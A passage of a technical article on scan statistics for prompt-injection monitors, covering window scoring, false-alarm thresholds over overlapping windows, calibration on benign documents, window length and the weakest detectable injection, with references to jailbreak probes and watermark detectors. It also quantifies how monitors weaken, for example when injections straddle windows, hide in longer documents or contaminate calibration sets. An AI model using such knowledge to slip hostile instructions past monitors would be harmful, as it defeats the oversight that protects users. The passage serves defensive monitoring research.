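*Scan Statistics* (Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein, 2009) traces this version to Joseph Naus, a Harvard graduate student who worked part-time for a research group funded by the US Navy. In April 1961 the group heard about a problem that probably came from the Navy's wish to detect ships gathering in one region of the ocean. The problem was to find the probability that, when N points fall at random on a line, some interval of a given length contains at least k of them. Naus's 1963 thesis gave an exact answer for cases where k is more than half of N. His 1966 paper, *Some Probabilities, Expectations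 and Variances for the Size of Largest Clusters*, covered both the largest number of points in any interval of fixed length and the shortest interval containing a fixed number of points. Token flags fit the discrete version of the problem, in which points can fall only at whole-number positions. In 1982 Naus brought the continuous and discrete versions together under one approximation.

Naus contrasted scanning with a fixed grid of adjacent, non-overlapping intervals. A grid divides the example into windows 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, with three tokens left over. The injection straddles two windows, and the best score is 1.20, about half the scan's best score.

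Turning scores into flags also loses information. In the running example, a window lying exactly on the 40-token injected span exceeds the threshold of 4.5 in 97% of cases. If the monitor instead flags tokens that score above 1, it has to require at least 19 flags out of 40 to keep false alarms as rare, and the injected span reaches 19 in only 68% of cases. Cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 do no better. Flags are more useful when a few benign tokens have extreme scores. A benign token with a score of 12, like the outlier in the previous section, adds 1.9 to the score of every 40-token window that contains it, but it adds only one flag to the count.

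Martin Kulldorff extended the scan to windows of varying size. In *Spatial disease clusters*, Kulldorff and Nagarwalla (1995) designed a test to find disease clusters of any size, anywhere on a map, without relying on administrative borders, and demonstrated it on leukaemia cases in upstate New York. Kulldorff's 1997 paper covers yes/no data and event counts, and SaTScan, a program for scanning maps and time series, lists it as the general theory.

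Raw counts aren't comparable between windows of different sizes, so this approach ranks windows by their likelihood ratios. Suppose the detector flags a known share p of benign tokens. A window with c flags among w tokens then has the log-likelihood ratio

c log(q/p) + (w − c) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], where q = c/w,

if q is greater than p, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.16, five flags in 10 tokens score 3.1, while twelve flags in 40 tokens score 2.4. The shorter window wins although it contains fewer than half as many flags.

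### Taking the maximum or the average

The scan statistic uses only the highest-scoring window. A monitor could instead average the likelihood ratios of all the windows. If δ and the length of the injection are known, and the injection is equally likely to start anywhere, this average is the exact likelihood ratio for the whole document. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has more power at the same false alarm rate. The scan has no such guarantee, because it relies on a single estimate of the unknown position.

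With δ = 1 and w = 4, the likelihood ratio of a window in the worked example is exp(S_t − 2). The ratio is 13.5 for window 8–11 and 4.1 for window 7–10, and the other ten ratios sum to 5.0. The average is 1.9, so these scores are 1.9 times as probable if the text contains a four-token injection as if it is benign. Window 8–11 contributes 60% of the total, so if there is an injection, the probability that it starts at token 8 is 60%. Because the ratios grow exponentially with the window sum, the best window tends to account for most of the average, and the two statistics then behave similarly.

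The scan and the average differ more when the interval's length is also unknown. Chan and Walther compared a scan over intervals of every length with an average of exp(Z²/2) over the same intervals. They simulated sequences of 10,000 scores and set both tests to a 5% false alarm rate. They raised the scores in one interval by enough to shift its sum by 4 standard errors, whatever its length.

| Length of raised interval | Power of the scan | Power of the average | Power of the condensed average |
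|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 28% | 36% |
| 500 | 41% | 58% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 72% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 91% | 91% |

A long raised interval overlaps many others that also score high, and the average combines the evidence from all of them. A short one raises only a few of the roughly 50 million intervals, and the rest dilute it, much as benign tokens dilute the whole-document average. The scan is instead weaker on long intervals. Its highest chance scores come mostly from very short intervals, because there are so many independent ones, and these scores raise the threshold for every length.

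The condensed average leaves out most of the long intervals, because shifting the ends of a long interval by a few tokens hardly changes its score. This recovers most of the lost power on short signals and makes the calculation much faster. Chan and Walther could find critical values for a million scores in hours, while the full average would have taken hundreds of days.

An injection of 40 tokens in 20,000 takes up 0.2% of the document, less than the 1% in the table's first row. The maximum is therefore a better choice than the plain average for the injections considered here, although the condensed average comes close. The maximum is also easier to use with imperfect scores, because it depends only on which window ranks highest, while the average requires roughly accurate likelihood ratios. If a classifier is overconfident, exponentiating its scores makes the error much worse.

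### Smoothing in Constitutional Classifiers++

Several detectors in the previous section already use a form of scanning. DeFuse, for example, scores a document by its highest-scoring 15-word window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar calculation in a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models in production. That system is meant to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards, rather than instructions hidden in documents. It focuses on conversations that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

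The relevant part is a linear probe, the first stage of a two-stage system. At each token, it converts the model's activations into a logit, z_t, the log-odds that the conversation is harmful. During training, the researchers replace each logit with the average of the last M:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M.

The sliding average prevents one token with an extreme activation from flagging an entire conversation. The system raises a flag if the smoothed logit crosses the threshold at any point, which, with this average, is the same as comparing a scan statistic with a threshold. Dividing by M instead of √M only changes the scale.

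The training labels apply to whole conversations, so the probe also has to learn which part of a harmful conversation matters. Its loss function gives position t a weight proportional to exp(z̄_t/τ), so the highest-scoring windows count most. A very small τ would put all the weight on the maximum, and a very large one would weight all positions equally. The researchers used τ = 1. Training directly on the highest probability reached so far worked less well. The researchers point out that only the highest-scoring position then produces a gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the probe's weights. A similar loss might help train injection detectors on documents where nobody has marked the injected span, though the paper doesn't test this.

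Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak conversations, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary ones. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most, to about 1.4%. The probe performed best at around M = 16 and worse with much shorter or longer windows. That window length may not carry over to short injected instructions, since a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens.

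When the probe runs on live conversations, an exponential moving average replaces the window:

e_t = (1 − λ)e_{t−1} + λz_t.

An exponential moving average gives each new logit a weight of λ and multiplies the weights of all earlier logits by 1 − λ. The probe needs to store only the previous average, whereas a sliding window would need the last M logits. Cunningham and colleagues chose the moving average for this reason, but they don't give a value for λ.

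For independent scores, an exponential average has as much noise as a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ tokens, which is a natural definition of its effective length. To match M = 16, λ has to be 2/17, or about 0.12. A token's weight then halves every 5.5 tokens, and the latest 16 tokens hold 86% of the total weight. The remaining 14% goes to older text, which a window would drop.

In the running example, a 40-token window lying on the injection scores 6.3 standard errors on average. An exponential average reaches at most 5.7, with λ ≈ 0.031 and an effective length of about 64 tokens. This loss is modest for a system that processes text as a model generates it. A document monitor usually has the full text before it starts, so storing 40 scores adds almost no overhead and it can use the window.

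## Setting the threshold when thousands of overlapping windows are tested

Even a low false alarm rate per window adds up over a long document. For N independent windows that each exceed the threshold with probability p, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Szczepaniak and colleagues estimate that DeFuse has a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm on a clean document of about 2,000 words, which contains 402 windows, when the false-positive rate per window is 1%. The limit for each window therefore has to be worked out from the false-alarm rate that is tolerable per document.

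### Correcting for the number of windows

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the document-level limit α by the number of windows:

p = α/N.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however strongly the events depend on each other. Testing each of N windows at level α/N therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α.

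The Šidák correction solves the first formula for p instead:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

The Šidák correction is exact when the windows are independent, and Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend it for DeFuse. It hardly differs from the Bonferroni correction when α, the false alarm rate allowed per document, is small. For 402 windows and an α of 1%, both corrections allow each window a false alarm rate of about 1 in 40,000.

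The running example, with 20,000 tokens and 40-token windows, has 19,961 windows. To keep the document-level false-positive rate at 1%, the Bonferroni correction sets the rate for each window to about one in two million, which gives a threshold of 4.89. Šidák's threshold is only 0.001 lower. A window that exactly covers the injected span scores 6.32 on average, so it exceeds 4.89 with probability Φ(6.32 − 4.89), or about 92%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

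A single window would need a threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false alarm rate, so testing 20,000 windows only about doubles the threshold. The correction still matters in short texts. The 15-token example in the previous section has 12 windows, so the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 3.14, and its best window scored only 2.30.

### Why high windows come in clumps

Bonferroni is safe but too strict for overlapping windows. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2019) gives the correlation between two windows of length w that start k tokens apart as 1 − k/w up to k = w and zero after that. Adjacent 40-token windows have a correlation of 0.975, so if one exceeds the threshold by chance, its neighbours probably will too.

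False alarms therefore occur in clusters. A person reading the alarms would treat five consecutive high-scoring windows in a benign document as one false alarm, but the Bonferroni correction counts them as five.

Clumps are common in other kinds of dependent data as well. *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008) describes the general pattern for sequences whose statistical behaviour stays the same throughout and whose distant values are nearly independent. Values above a high level typically appear in clusters, and the clusters themselves occur at random, at a constant average rate. If a document has λ clumps on average, the chance that it has none is then about e^(−λ), so its false alarm rate is

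1 − e^(−λ).

The monitor needs to know how often clumps occur, not how often windows exceed the threshold.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky simulated a million sequences of independent normal scores, each with 2,001 overlapping windows of 20 scores. At a threshold of 4, Bonferroni's calculation gives an upper limit of 6.3% on the false alarm rate, but the simulated rate was 2.6%.

### How often a clump occurs

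A rough argument gives the rate of clumps. Suppose a benign window's score, which is the sum of its w token scores divided by √w, has just reached the threshold b. Its token scores then average b/√w. When the window moves by one token, one of these raised scores leaves and an ordinary benign score, with mean 0, enters, so the window score falls by b/w on average. The change has a variance of about 2/w because two token scores are involved.

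For b = 4.65 and w = 40, the average fall is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the window score can hover around the threshold for a few positions before it drops.

Suppose the window moved smoothly instead of jumping from token to token. Near the threshold, its score would behave like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with a downward drift of b/w and a variance of 2/w per token. On average, such a path spends a time above its starting level equal to its variance divided by twice the square of its drift, which here is w/b² tokens.

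We also know how much of the document lies above the threshold in total. A benign window exceeds b with probability 1 − Φ(b), which is close to φ(b)/b when b is large, where φ is the normal density. Dividing this by the average length of a clump gives the number of clumps per token:

(φ(b)/b) ÷ (w/b²) = b·φ(b)/w.

A document of n tokens would then have (n/w)·b·φ(b) clumps on average.

This is too many, because real windows move in whole tokens. A smooth path can rise above b and fall back between two positions, where there is no window to raise an alarm. The statistician David Siegmund worked out the correction, a factor ν(x) that is close to exp(−0.583x) when x is small. In this problem x is b√(2/w), which is twice the average fall divided by its standard deviation. The full formula is

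λ = (n/w)·b·φ(b)·ν(b√(2/w)).

Fang and Siegmund (2014), in *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence*, prove a more general version of this result and a bound on its error. The constant in the bound is too large to be useful in practice, so they checked the formula by simulation. For 1,000 scores, 50-token windows and a threshold of 3.54, the formula gave a false alarm rate of 3.31%, and 10,000 simulations gave 3.34%. At a threshold of 2.83, the figures were 24.3% and 26.2%. The formula also gives 2.5% for the case where Noonan and Zhigljavsky's simulated rate was 2.6%. It is most accurate at the high thresholds a monitor uses.

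In the running example, n/w is 500. At b = 4.65, φ(b) is 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, so the smooth version gives 500 × 4.65 × 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0187 clumps per document. In the correction, x = 4.65 × √(2/40) = 1.04 and ν = 0.545, which lowers the rate to 0.0102. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (Fang, Li and Siegmund, 2016) and Fang and Siegmund both give a closer approximation to ν, which makes the rate 0.0100. A threshold of 4.65 therefore produces the intended 1% false alarm rate.

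With the threshold at 4.65, power rises to Φ(6.32 − 4.65), or about 95%. At Bonferroni's threshold of 4.89, the same formula gives a false alarm rate of 0.33%, a third of the allowed rate. This is because high-scoring windows come in clumps of about three, and the Bonferroni correction counts each window in a clump as a separate false alarm.

The threshold also has to rise with document length. The table keeps the 40-token span, δ = 1 and the 1% document-level rate.

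| Document length (tokens) | Bonferroni threshold | Power | Threshold from clumps | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.41 | 97% | 4.11 | 99% |
| 20,000 | 4.89 | 92% | 4.65 | 95% |
| 200,000 | 5.33 | 84% | 5.13 | 88% |

Hiding the instruction in a document ten times as long helps an attacker a little, but much less than it would against a monitor that averages the whole document.

Detectors that only flag tokens need a different formula, and Fang and Siegmund give a simple one. Suppose a detector flags a share p of benign tokens, and the monitor raises an alarm when a window of w tokens contains at least c flags. The expected number of clumps is the number of windows, times the probability that a window has exactly c flags, times (c/w − p). The last factor is the chance that every later window in the neighbourhood has fewer than c flags, so the formula counts each clump once, at its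 last window.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of benign tokens and raises an alarm when any window of 30 tokens contains at least 12 flags. A document of 7,680 tokens has 7,651 such windows, and each has exactly 12 flags with probability 0.000013. Multiplying the number of windows by this probability and by c/w − p = 12/30 − 0.1 = 0.3 gives an average of 0.030 clumps of windows that reach the threshold, so the false alarm rate is 2.9% per document. Fang and Siegmund cite a very accurate earlier calculation that also gives 2.9%.

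When scores are independent, clumping is a good reason to use a lower threshold than Bonferroni's. Another option is to test fewer windows. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) analyses both a Bonferroni scan and a test that uses a sparse set of intervals to approximate all the others. Either option brings a modest gain in the running example, lowering the threshold by 0.24 and raising power by three percentage points. Correlated scores can cause a much larger error by making the threshold too low.

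### When neighbouring scores are correlated

Everything so far assumes independent token scores, but a table, a legal clause or a list of commands can raise the scores of many tokens in a row even without an injection.

Autocorrelation measures how closely scores resemble others nearby. Suppose it is 0.5 between neighbouring tokens and halves with each further step, to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The variance of a long window's sum is then larger than under independence by a factor of

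1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3.

For a 40-token window, the factor is slightly lower, at 2.9, because tokens near the ends have fewer neighbors inside the window. If the monitor still divides the sum by √w, benign window scores have a standard deviation of √2.9, or about 1.70, instead of 1.

A threshold of 4.65 is now only 2.73 actual standard deviations above the mean, so a benign window exceeds it about once in 300 instead of once in 600,000. Putting b = 2.73 into the clump formula gives around nine clumps per document, so well over 99% of benign documents would raise an alarm. The formula isn't exact for correlated scores, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the precise number. Bonferroni would not help much, because its threshold of 4.89 also assumes that window scores have a standard deviation of 1.

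To get back to a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor has to raise the threshold to about 4.65 × 1.70 = 7.9. That is higher than the injected window's average score of 6.3, so power falls from 95% to about 17%. Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms but can't recover the lost information, because twenty correlated tokens carry far less information than twenty independent ones.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured the correlation between token scores from a recurrent network that detects false statements in a language model's output. On clean text, neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. Correlations across all distances would increase the variance of a very long window's sum by a factor of about 22, compared with independent scores. This is probably an extreme case, because a recurrent network carries information from one token to the next and so smooths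 its own scores. A classifier applied to overlapping passages would have a similar problem.

Itkin also warns against confusing false alarm rates per token with rates per document. The outputs in that study averaged about 120 tokens, so a 1% false alarm rate per document would require a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per token. This calculation assumes that each token is an independent chance to raise a false alarm. Itkin's scores are smooth, so many false alarms would fall in the same clump, and the limit per token should be less strict.

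Other recent monitors have the same problem. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who detect jailbreak suffixes from token entropy, say that strong dependence between tokens violates the standard assumptions and that their method has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a monitor for a reasoning model's output. Its formal guarantee holds only if the expected signal, given the text so far, stays below a limit at every token, but the researchers set that limit from average behaviour on healthy outputs. Because the signal is autocorrelated, it may run above the limit in some passages, and the guarantee doesn't cover the monitor as deployed.

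Standardizing with the measured standard deviation of benign window scores captures most of the effect of correlation. The standard deviation should not be estimated from differences between neighbouring scores, a method that Fang, Li and Siegmund warn is inappropriate for autocorrelated data. Such estimates are popular in change-point problems because a few shifts in the mean barely affect them, but with a correlation of 0.5, half the average squared difference is only half the true variance. Together with the factor of 2.9, this would make the monitor underestimate the variance of a window's sum by a factor of 5.8.

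A more complete calculation would use the whole pattern of correlations. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) introduces a computational method that takes the window size and the covariance of the scores as inputs. But a monitor could rely on this method only if the pattern were the same in emails, source code and annual reports, which is unlikely.

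The false alarm rate also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Noonan and Zhigljavsky repeated some simulations with Laplace scores, which produce extreme values more often than normally distributed scores do. With 20-token windows and a threshold of 3, the false alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 9.2%. With 100-token windows it hardly changed, because the sum of many scores is closer to normally distributed.

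Those thresholds are lower than a monitor would use, and the normal approximation is less accurate at higher ones. For 40-token windows of Laplace scores, a standard tail approximation gives a probability of exceeding 4.65 that is nearly three times the value from the normal approximation. The error could be larger still for token scores with a few very large values.

### What happened to DeFuse as documents grew

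Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse with a fixed threshold on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. They cut the emails into non-overlapping pieces of seven lengths, with 500 benign documents at each length, and flagged a document if any 15-word window scored at least 0.5.

The first two columns below come from their table, and the other two are calculated from it. If clumps occur at a constant rate, the false alarm rate is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of clumps per document, so λ = −ln(1 − false alarm rate).

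| Words | Benign documents flagged | −ln(1 − rate) | Clumps per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17.0% | 0.19 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 30.6% | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 58.4% | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 85.6% | 1.94 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 4.14 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 | 100% | – | – |

The false alarm rate rises from 6.4% to 100%, but the rate of clumps stays between 3.3 and 4.1 per 1,000 words. Much of that variation could be chance. At 1,000 words, for example, only 8 of the 500 documents raised no alarm, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate noticeably. At 2,000 words, a rate of 3.7 clumps per 1,000 words implies that fewer than one document in 500 would raise no alarm, and all of them raised one.

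This is good evidence that the constant-rate model describes real text reasonably well, even where the normal formula for the rate doesn't apply. It also means that the threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place, and that the classifier had not become much worse at telling attacks from benign text. Its AUC fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9978, and at 2,000 words, a threshold just above the highest-scoring benign document would still have caught 96.8% of the attacks.

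Summary measures can hide this. At 2,000 words DeFuse's F1 score was 0.67, the same score a detector would get by flagging every document when half of them contain attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that F1 at a fixed threshold reflects where the threshold is set rather than how good the detector is. Choosing the threshold to maximize F1 doesn't solve the problem, because it puts no limit on false alarms.

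DeFuse's results on full-length documents, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms on Enron emails, are a second test of the model. The last column is again calculated by dividing −ln(1 − rate) by the number of windows in a document of median length.

| Collection | Windows | Benign documents flagged | Clumps per 1,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 38 | 5.8% | 1.6 |
| Clinton emails | 38 | 9.3% | 2.6 |
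| C4 (web pages) | 40 | 17.7% | 4.9 |
| Wikipedia | 193 | 46.0% | 3.2 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 1,335 | 83.9% | 1.4 |

The number of windows explains the false-alarm rate on government reports well. At the per-window rate from Enron, a document with 1,335 windows would raise a false alarm 88% of the time, close to the actual 84%.

The number of windows doesn't explain the result for web pages, which have almost the same number as the Enron emails but three times the false alarm rate. A minority of very long pages could account for some of the difference, since the window counts are for a document of median length. But the collections probably also differ in how often ordinary text resembles an attack. If so, a threshold that adjusts only for length would still be wrong for some of them.

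### Setting the threshold from whole benign documents

The monitor can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the scan statistic directly. It runs the complete scan on each document in a benign calibration set and records only the highest window score. These maxima already include the effects of overlap, correlation and unusual score distributions. The threshold is then a high quantile of these maxima, such as the value that 1% of them exceed.

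The maxima have to come from documents of similar length, because maxima rise with document length. A simple approach is to sort the calibration documents into length bins and set a separate threshold for each. The bins shouldn't be too wide. If a bin's documents are spread evenly between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens and its overall false alarm rate is 1%, the constant-rate model predicts a rate of about 0.7% for the shortest documents and 1.3% for the longest.

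Suppose a bin contains m calibration documents. The monitor computes k = α(m + 1), rounded down, and raises an alarm when a new document's maximum is higher than the k-th highest maximum in the bin. With 99 documents and α = 1%, k is 1, so the threshold is the highest maximum. With 999 documents it is the tenth highest.

This procedure's guarantee doesn't depend on any model of the scores. It requires only that a new benign document and the calibration documents be exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to appear in any order. Each of 100 exchangeable documents has the same chance of having the highest maximum score, so a new document's maximum exceeds those of all 99 calibration documents at most 1% of the time. Tokens within a document can depend on each other in any way, because exchangeability is required only between whole documents.

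A 1% limit requires at least 99 documents per bin, because with fewer, k is zero and no score is high enough to justify an alarm. But 99 documents give only a rough threshold. The 1% guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the true false alarm rate for any one set may be higher. With 99 documents, there is a 13% to 14% chance that the true rate is above 2%. With 299 the chance is about 6%, and with 999 it is about 0.5%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the monitor can use the highest of 299 maxima as its threshold.

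When the signal is strong, raising the threshold reduces power fairly little. In the running example, raising it by 0.15 halves the false alarm rate and lowers power only from 95% to 94%. Setting it 0.15 too low doubles the number of false alarms.

Watermark detection is one example of this kind of calibration. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds to its text so a detector can recognize it later. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens across a text instead of writing from left to right. The detector divides a text into units of a fixed number of tokens and averages their watermark scores. Paraphrasing can shift the boundaries of these units, so the detector tries several unit sizes.

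Each text belongs to a length bin, and the detector compares it only with unwatermarked texts in the same bin. For each unit size it computes

(1 + number of calibration texts scoring at least as high) / (m + 1),

which is a p-value, the probability of such a high score in an unwatermarked text. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the new text along with the others and prevents a p-value of zero. The detector takes the smallest p-value across the unit sizes and multiplies it by the number of sizes, which is a Bonferroni correction. Ma and colleagues prove that this keeps the false positive rate within its limit if the texts in each bin are exchangeable.

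The correction increases the number of calibration texts needed. With five unit sizes and a 1% limit, the smallest p-value has to be 0.2% or less, which takes at least 499 texts per bin. DenMark's scan searches over unit sizes but averages over the whole text, whereas an injection monitor looks for the highest-scoring position. The monitor takes the maximum over positions before calibrating, so it doesn't need a separate correction for them.

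In theory, some watermark detectors don't need calibration texts. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses a secret key to assign a pseudorandom score between 0 and 1 to each combination of a byte and its context. If a text has no watermark and the detector counts repeated combinations only once, these scores are independent and uniform. The exact distribution of their average is then known for every length, which gives a threshold for any false alarm rate. Even so, Wang and Li calibrated their thresholds on human-written text for their experiments. An injection monitor can't use a secret key to make its scores independent, because they come from the meaning and wording of the text.

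The guarantee requires calibration documents that were not used to train the scorer, which may score its own training texts unusually low. They must also resemble the monitor's real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that a strong shift in benign prompts could make their detector less accurate or require recalibration. DeFuse's results on web pages suggest keeping separate thresholds for very different kinds of documents, if there are enough of each.

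Attacks hidden in the calibration set can also push the threshold too high. Suppose 20 of 999 supposedly benign documents contain injections and score higher than the other 979. A threshold at the tenth-highest maximum then falls in the middle of the injected documents, and the monitor misses about half of similar attacks. A person should read the highest-scoring calibration documents before the monitor uses them.

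A false-alarm limit per document also does not determine the false discovery rate (the share of flagged spans that are benign) or how many alarms will be correct when attacks are rare.

### When there are too few documents

A monitor for long contracts or research reports may have only a few dozen benign examples, but block resampling can make more use of them. We cut the benign documents' token scores into blocks of consecutive tokens, draw blocks at random with replacement, and join them until they reach the required length. We then scan this artificial document, record its maximum window score, and repeat the process a thousand times or more.

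Resampling single tokens would destroy the correlation between neighbours and bring back the error that calibration is meant to prevent. The blocks therefore have to be much longer than both the window and the distance over which scores are correlated. With 400-token blocks and 40-token windows, about 10% of windows cross a join and mix two unrelated passages. The monitor can leave those windows out, but the artificial document then provides slightly fewer windows than a real document of the same length.

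Resampling can't create rare events that the original documents don't contain. If 30 benign documents of 20,000 tokens each are split into 1,500 blocks, and each artificial document uses 50 of them, the block with the highest window score appears in about 3.3% of artificial documents. The top 1% of maxima will therefore all equal the highest score in the original data. Using the highest score from the 30 real documents as the threshold guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/31, or 3.2%, so resampling adds almost nothing. Resampling is more useful for a 10% limit, or for building long documents from a large supply of short ones.

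Mixing blocks also makes the artificial documents more alike than real ones. If a few unusual documents, such as those full of code, produce most of the false alarms, resampling spreads these alarms across the artificial documents. This usually makes the estimated document-level false-alarm rate too high, so the threshold is stricter than necessary, which limits false alarms but reduces power.

To reach 1% with so little data, the monitor has to extrapolate. It can count the clumps above several lower thresholds, measure how quickly the count falls as the threshold rises, and extend the curve. If scores were independent and normal, the 600,000 tokens in those 30 documents would contain about 29 clumps above 3.5, five above 4 and 0.3 above 4.65. The first two counts are large enough to roughly estimate the third. The extrapolation assumes that the highest scores come from the same kind of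 text as the moderately high ones, and a single benign document that contains its own instructions could violate that assumption.

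## Choosing the window length and the step

The thresholds in the previous section assumed a 40-token window and a 40-token injection. In practice, the attacker chooses the injection length L, and the defender has to set the monitor's window length w and step s without knowing L.

### How much signal a window catches

Suppose m of a window's w tokens lie inside the injected span. Each of them raises the window's sum by δ on average, so after dividing by √w the window's score rises by δm/√w. The overlap m can't be larger than the window or the span, so the best-placed window has a signal of

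δ·min(w, L)/√w.

While the window is shorter than the span, the signal-to-noise ratio is δ√w, which grows with w because every extra token carries signal. Once the window is longer than the span, the ratio is δL/√w, which shrinks as w grows because the extra tokens add only noise. The ratio is greatest at w = L, where it is δ√L.

Making the window too short reduces the signal as much as making it too long by the same factor. In the running example, a 10-token window and a 160-token window are each off by a factor of four, and both halve the signal from 6.3 to 3.2.

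If the threshold is b, the best-placed window exceeds it with probability

Φ(δ·min(w, L)/√w − b).

This formula covers only one window, but a scan usually has more than one chance to detect the span. Four separate 10-token windows fit inside a 40-token span, and 121 160-token windows contain all of it. The last column of the table accounts for these extra chances, using an approximation for the highest value among many overlapping windows. Each threshold gives a 1% false alarm rate per document.

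| Window (tokens) | Signal | Threshold | Power of the best-placed window | Power of the whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.82 | 5% | about 40% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 39% | about 80% |
| **40** | **6.3** | **4.65** | **95%** | **about 96%** |
| 80 | 4.5 | 4.53 | 48% | about 80% |
| 160 | 3.2 | 4.40 | 11% | about 40% |

Being wrong by a factor of two is tolerable, but being wrong by a factor of four costs more than half the power.

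These figures hold the span at 40 tokens. If the instruction is longer and δ stays at 1, a 40-token window still has a signal of 6.3, because it fits inside the span. Longer windows help when the instruction is longer and δ is smaller. With L = 160 and δ = 0.5, a 160-token window has a signal of 6.3, while a 40-token window has only 3.2. Such injections are realistic. The standard attack on papers in Liu and colleagues' *LongPIBench* runs to perhaps 170 tokens, and much of it is ordinary praise for the paper.

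### How far to move the window

A window of the right length still loses signal if it doesn't line up with the span. If 40-token windows don't overlap, the span can fall half in one window and half in the next. Each window then contains 20 injected tokens and has a signal of 3.2, the same as a window four times as long as the span.

With a step of s tokens, some window always starts within s/2 tokens of the start of the span. If the window length w matches the length of the span, that window misses at most s/(2w) of the signal. The maximum loss is half for non-overlapping windows, a quarter for a step of w/2 and an eighth for a step of w/4.

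Larger steps also mean fewer windows, which lowers the threshold a little. In the running example, there are only 500 non-overlapping 40-token windows, and the Bonferroni threshold falls from 4.89 to 4.11. Power is 99% if the span fills one window exactly and 31% if it straddles two equally, with an average of about 70% over all alignments. With a step of 10, the threshold is 4.42, and even the worst-placed span has a signal of 5.5 in its two nearest windows. Each of those windows exceeds the threshold 87% of the time, and either one is enough to detect the span.

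When the token scores already exist, a running sum lets the window move one token at a time with almost no extra computation, so there is no reason to use a larger step. When a classifier has to process every window separately, a step of one token takes 19,961 runs per document, and a step of 10 takes 1,997. DeFuse scores 15-word windows five words apart, so the closest window misses at most two words of a 15-word instruction.

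A monitor can also compensate for the step by making the window slightly longer. If windows are at least L + s − 1 tokens long, some window will contain the whole span wherever it falls. For a 40-token span and a step of 10, that minimum is 49 tokens, which gives a signal of 40/√49 ≈ 5.7 at every alignment, compared with 5.5 at worst for a 40-token window.

### The weakest injection that any monitor can find

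In a long document, an injection is detectable only if

δ√L is at least about √(2 ln(n/L)).

The left side is the signal in a perfectly placed window, and the right side is roughly the highest score that benign text produces by chance. The earlier formula for the highest of n independent scores, √(2 ln n), becomes √(2 ln(n/L)) here because a document of n tokens holds n/L non-overlapping windows of length L.

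To see why no method can do better, suppose the monitor is given L and the injection is guaranteed to exactly fill one of the n/L blocks. Replacing each block with its sum then loses no information about the injection. The running example has 500 sums, an unknown one of which has a raised mean. If that sum is usually lower than the highest of the other 499, it provides very little evidence of an injection. Arias-Castro, Donoho and Huo (2005), in *Near-Optimal Detection of Geometric Objects by Fast Multiscale Methods*, use this argument for very short intervals and call it the needle-in-a-haystack problem. Below the limit, the two error rates of any test add up to nearly 1 in a large enough data set, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The limit also applies to a monitor without the extra information, since it can't do better than one that has it.

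Dümbgen and Spokoiny (2001) derived the version that depends on length in *Multiscale Testing of Qualitative Hypotheses*, with the term √(2 ln(1/r)) for a window covering a share r of the data. They studied smooth bumps in a continuous signal, whereas Chan and Walther state the limit for a flat rise in the mean, which is the model used here.

For the running example, √(2 ln 500) is 3.53, and dividing by √40 gives δ ≈ 0.56. In a document of 1,000,000 tokens, √(2 ln 25,000) is 4.50 and δ ≈ 0.71. Making the document 50 times longer raises the required signal strength δ by only 28%. If a monitor averaged the whole document instead, the required δ would rise by a factor of √50, or about 7.

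This limit describes very large documents, and a monitor needs a stronger signal to work reliably. At δ = 0.56, the window on the injection passes the threshold of 4.65 only 13% of the time. Passing it 95% of the time requires a δ of about 1.0. For 1,000,000 tokens, the threshold rises to 5.44 and the required δ to about 1.12, so the effect of document length is just as mild at these practical settings.

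The same formula gives the length of the shortest injection worth searching for. With δ = 1 and a context of 20,000 tokens, a span has to be about 15 tokens long to reach the limit. With δ = 2, four or five tokens are enough. Windows much shorter than these lengths add false alarms and detect almost no injections.

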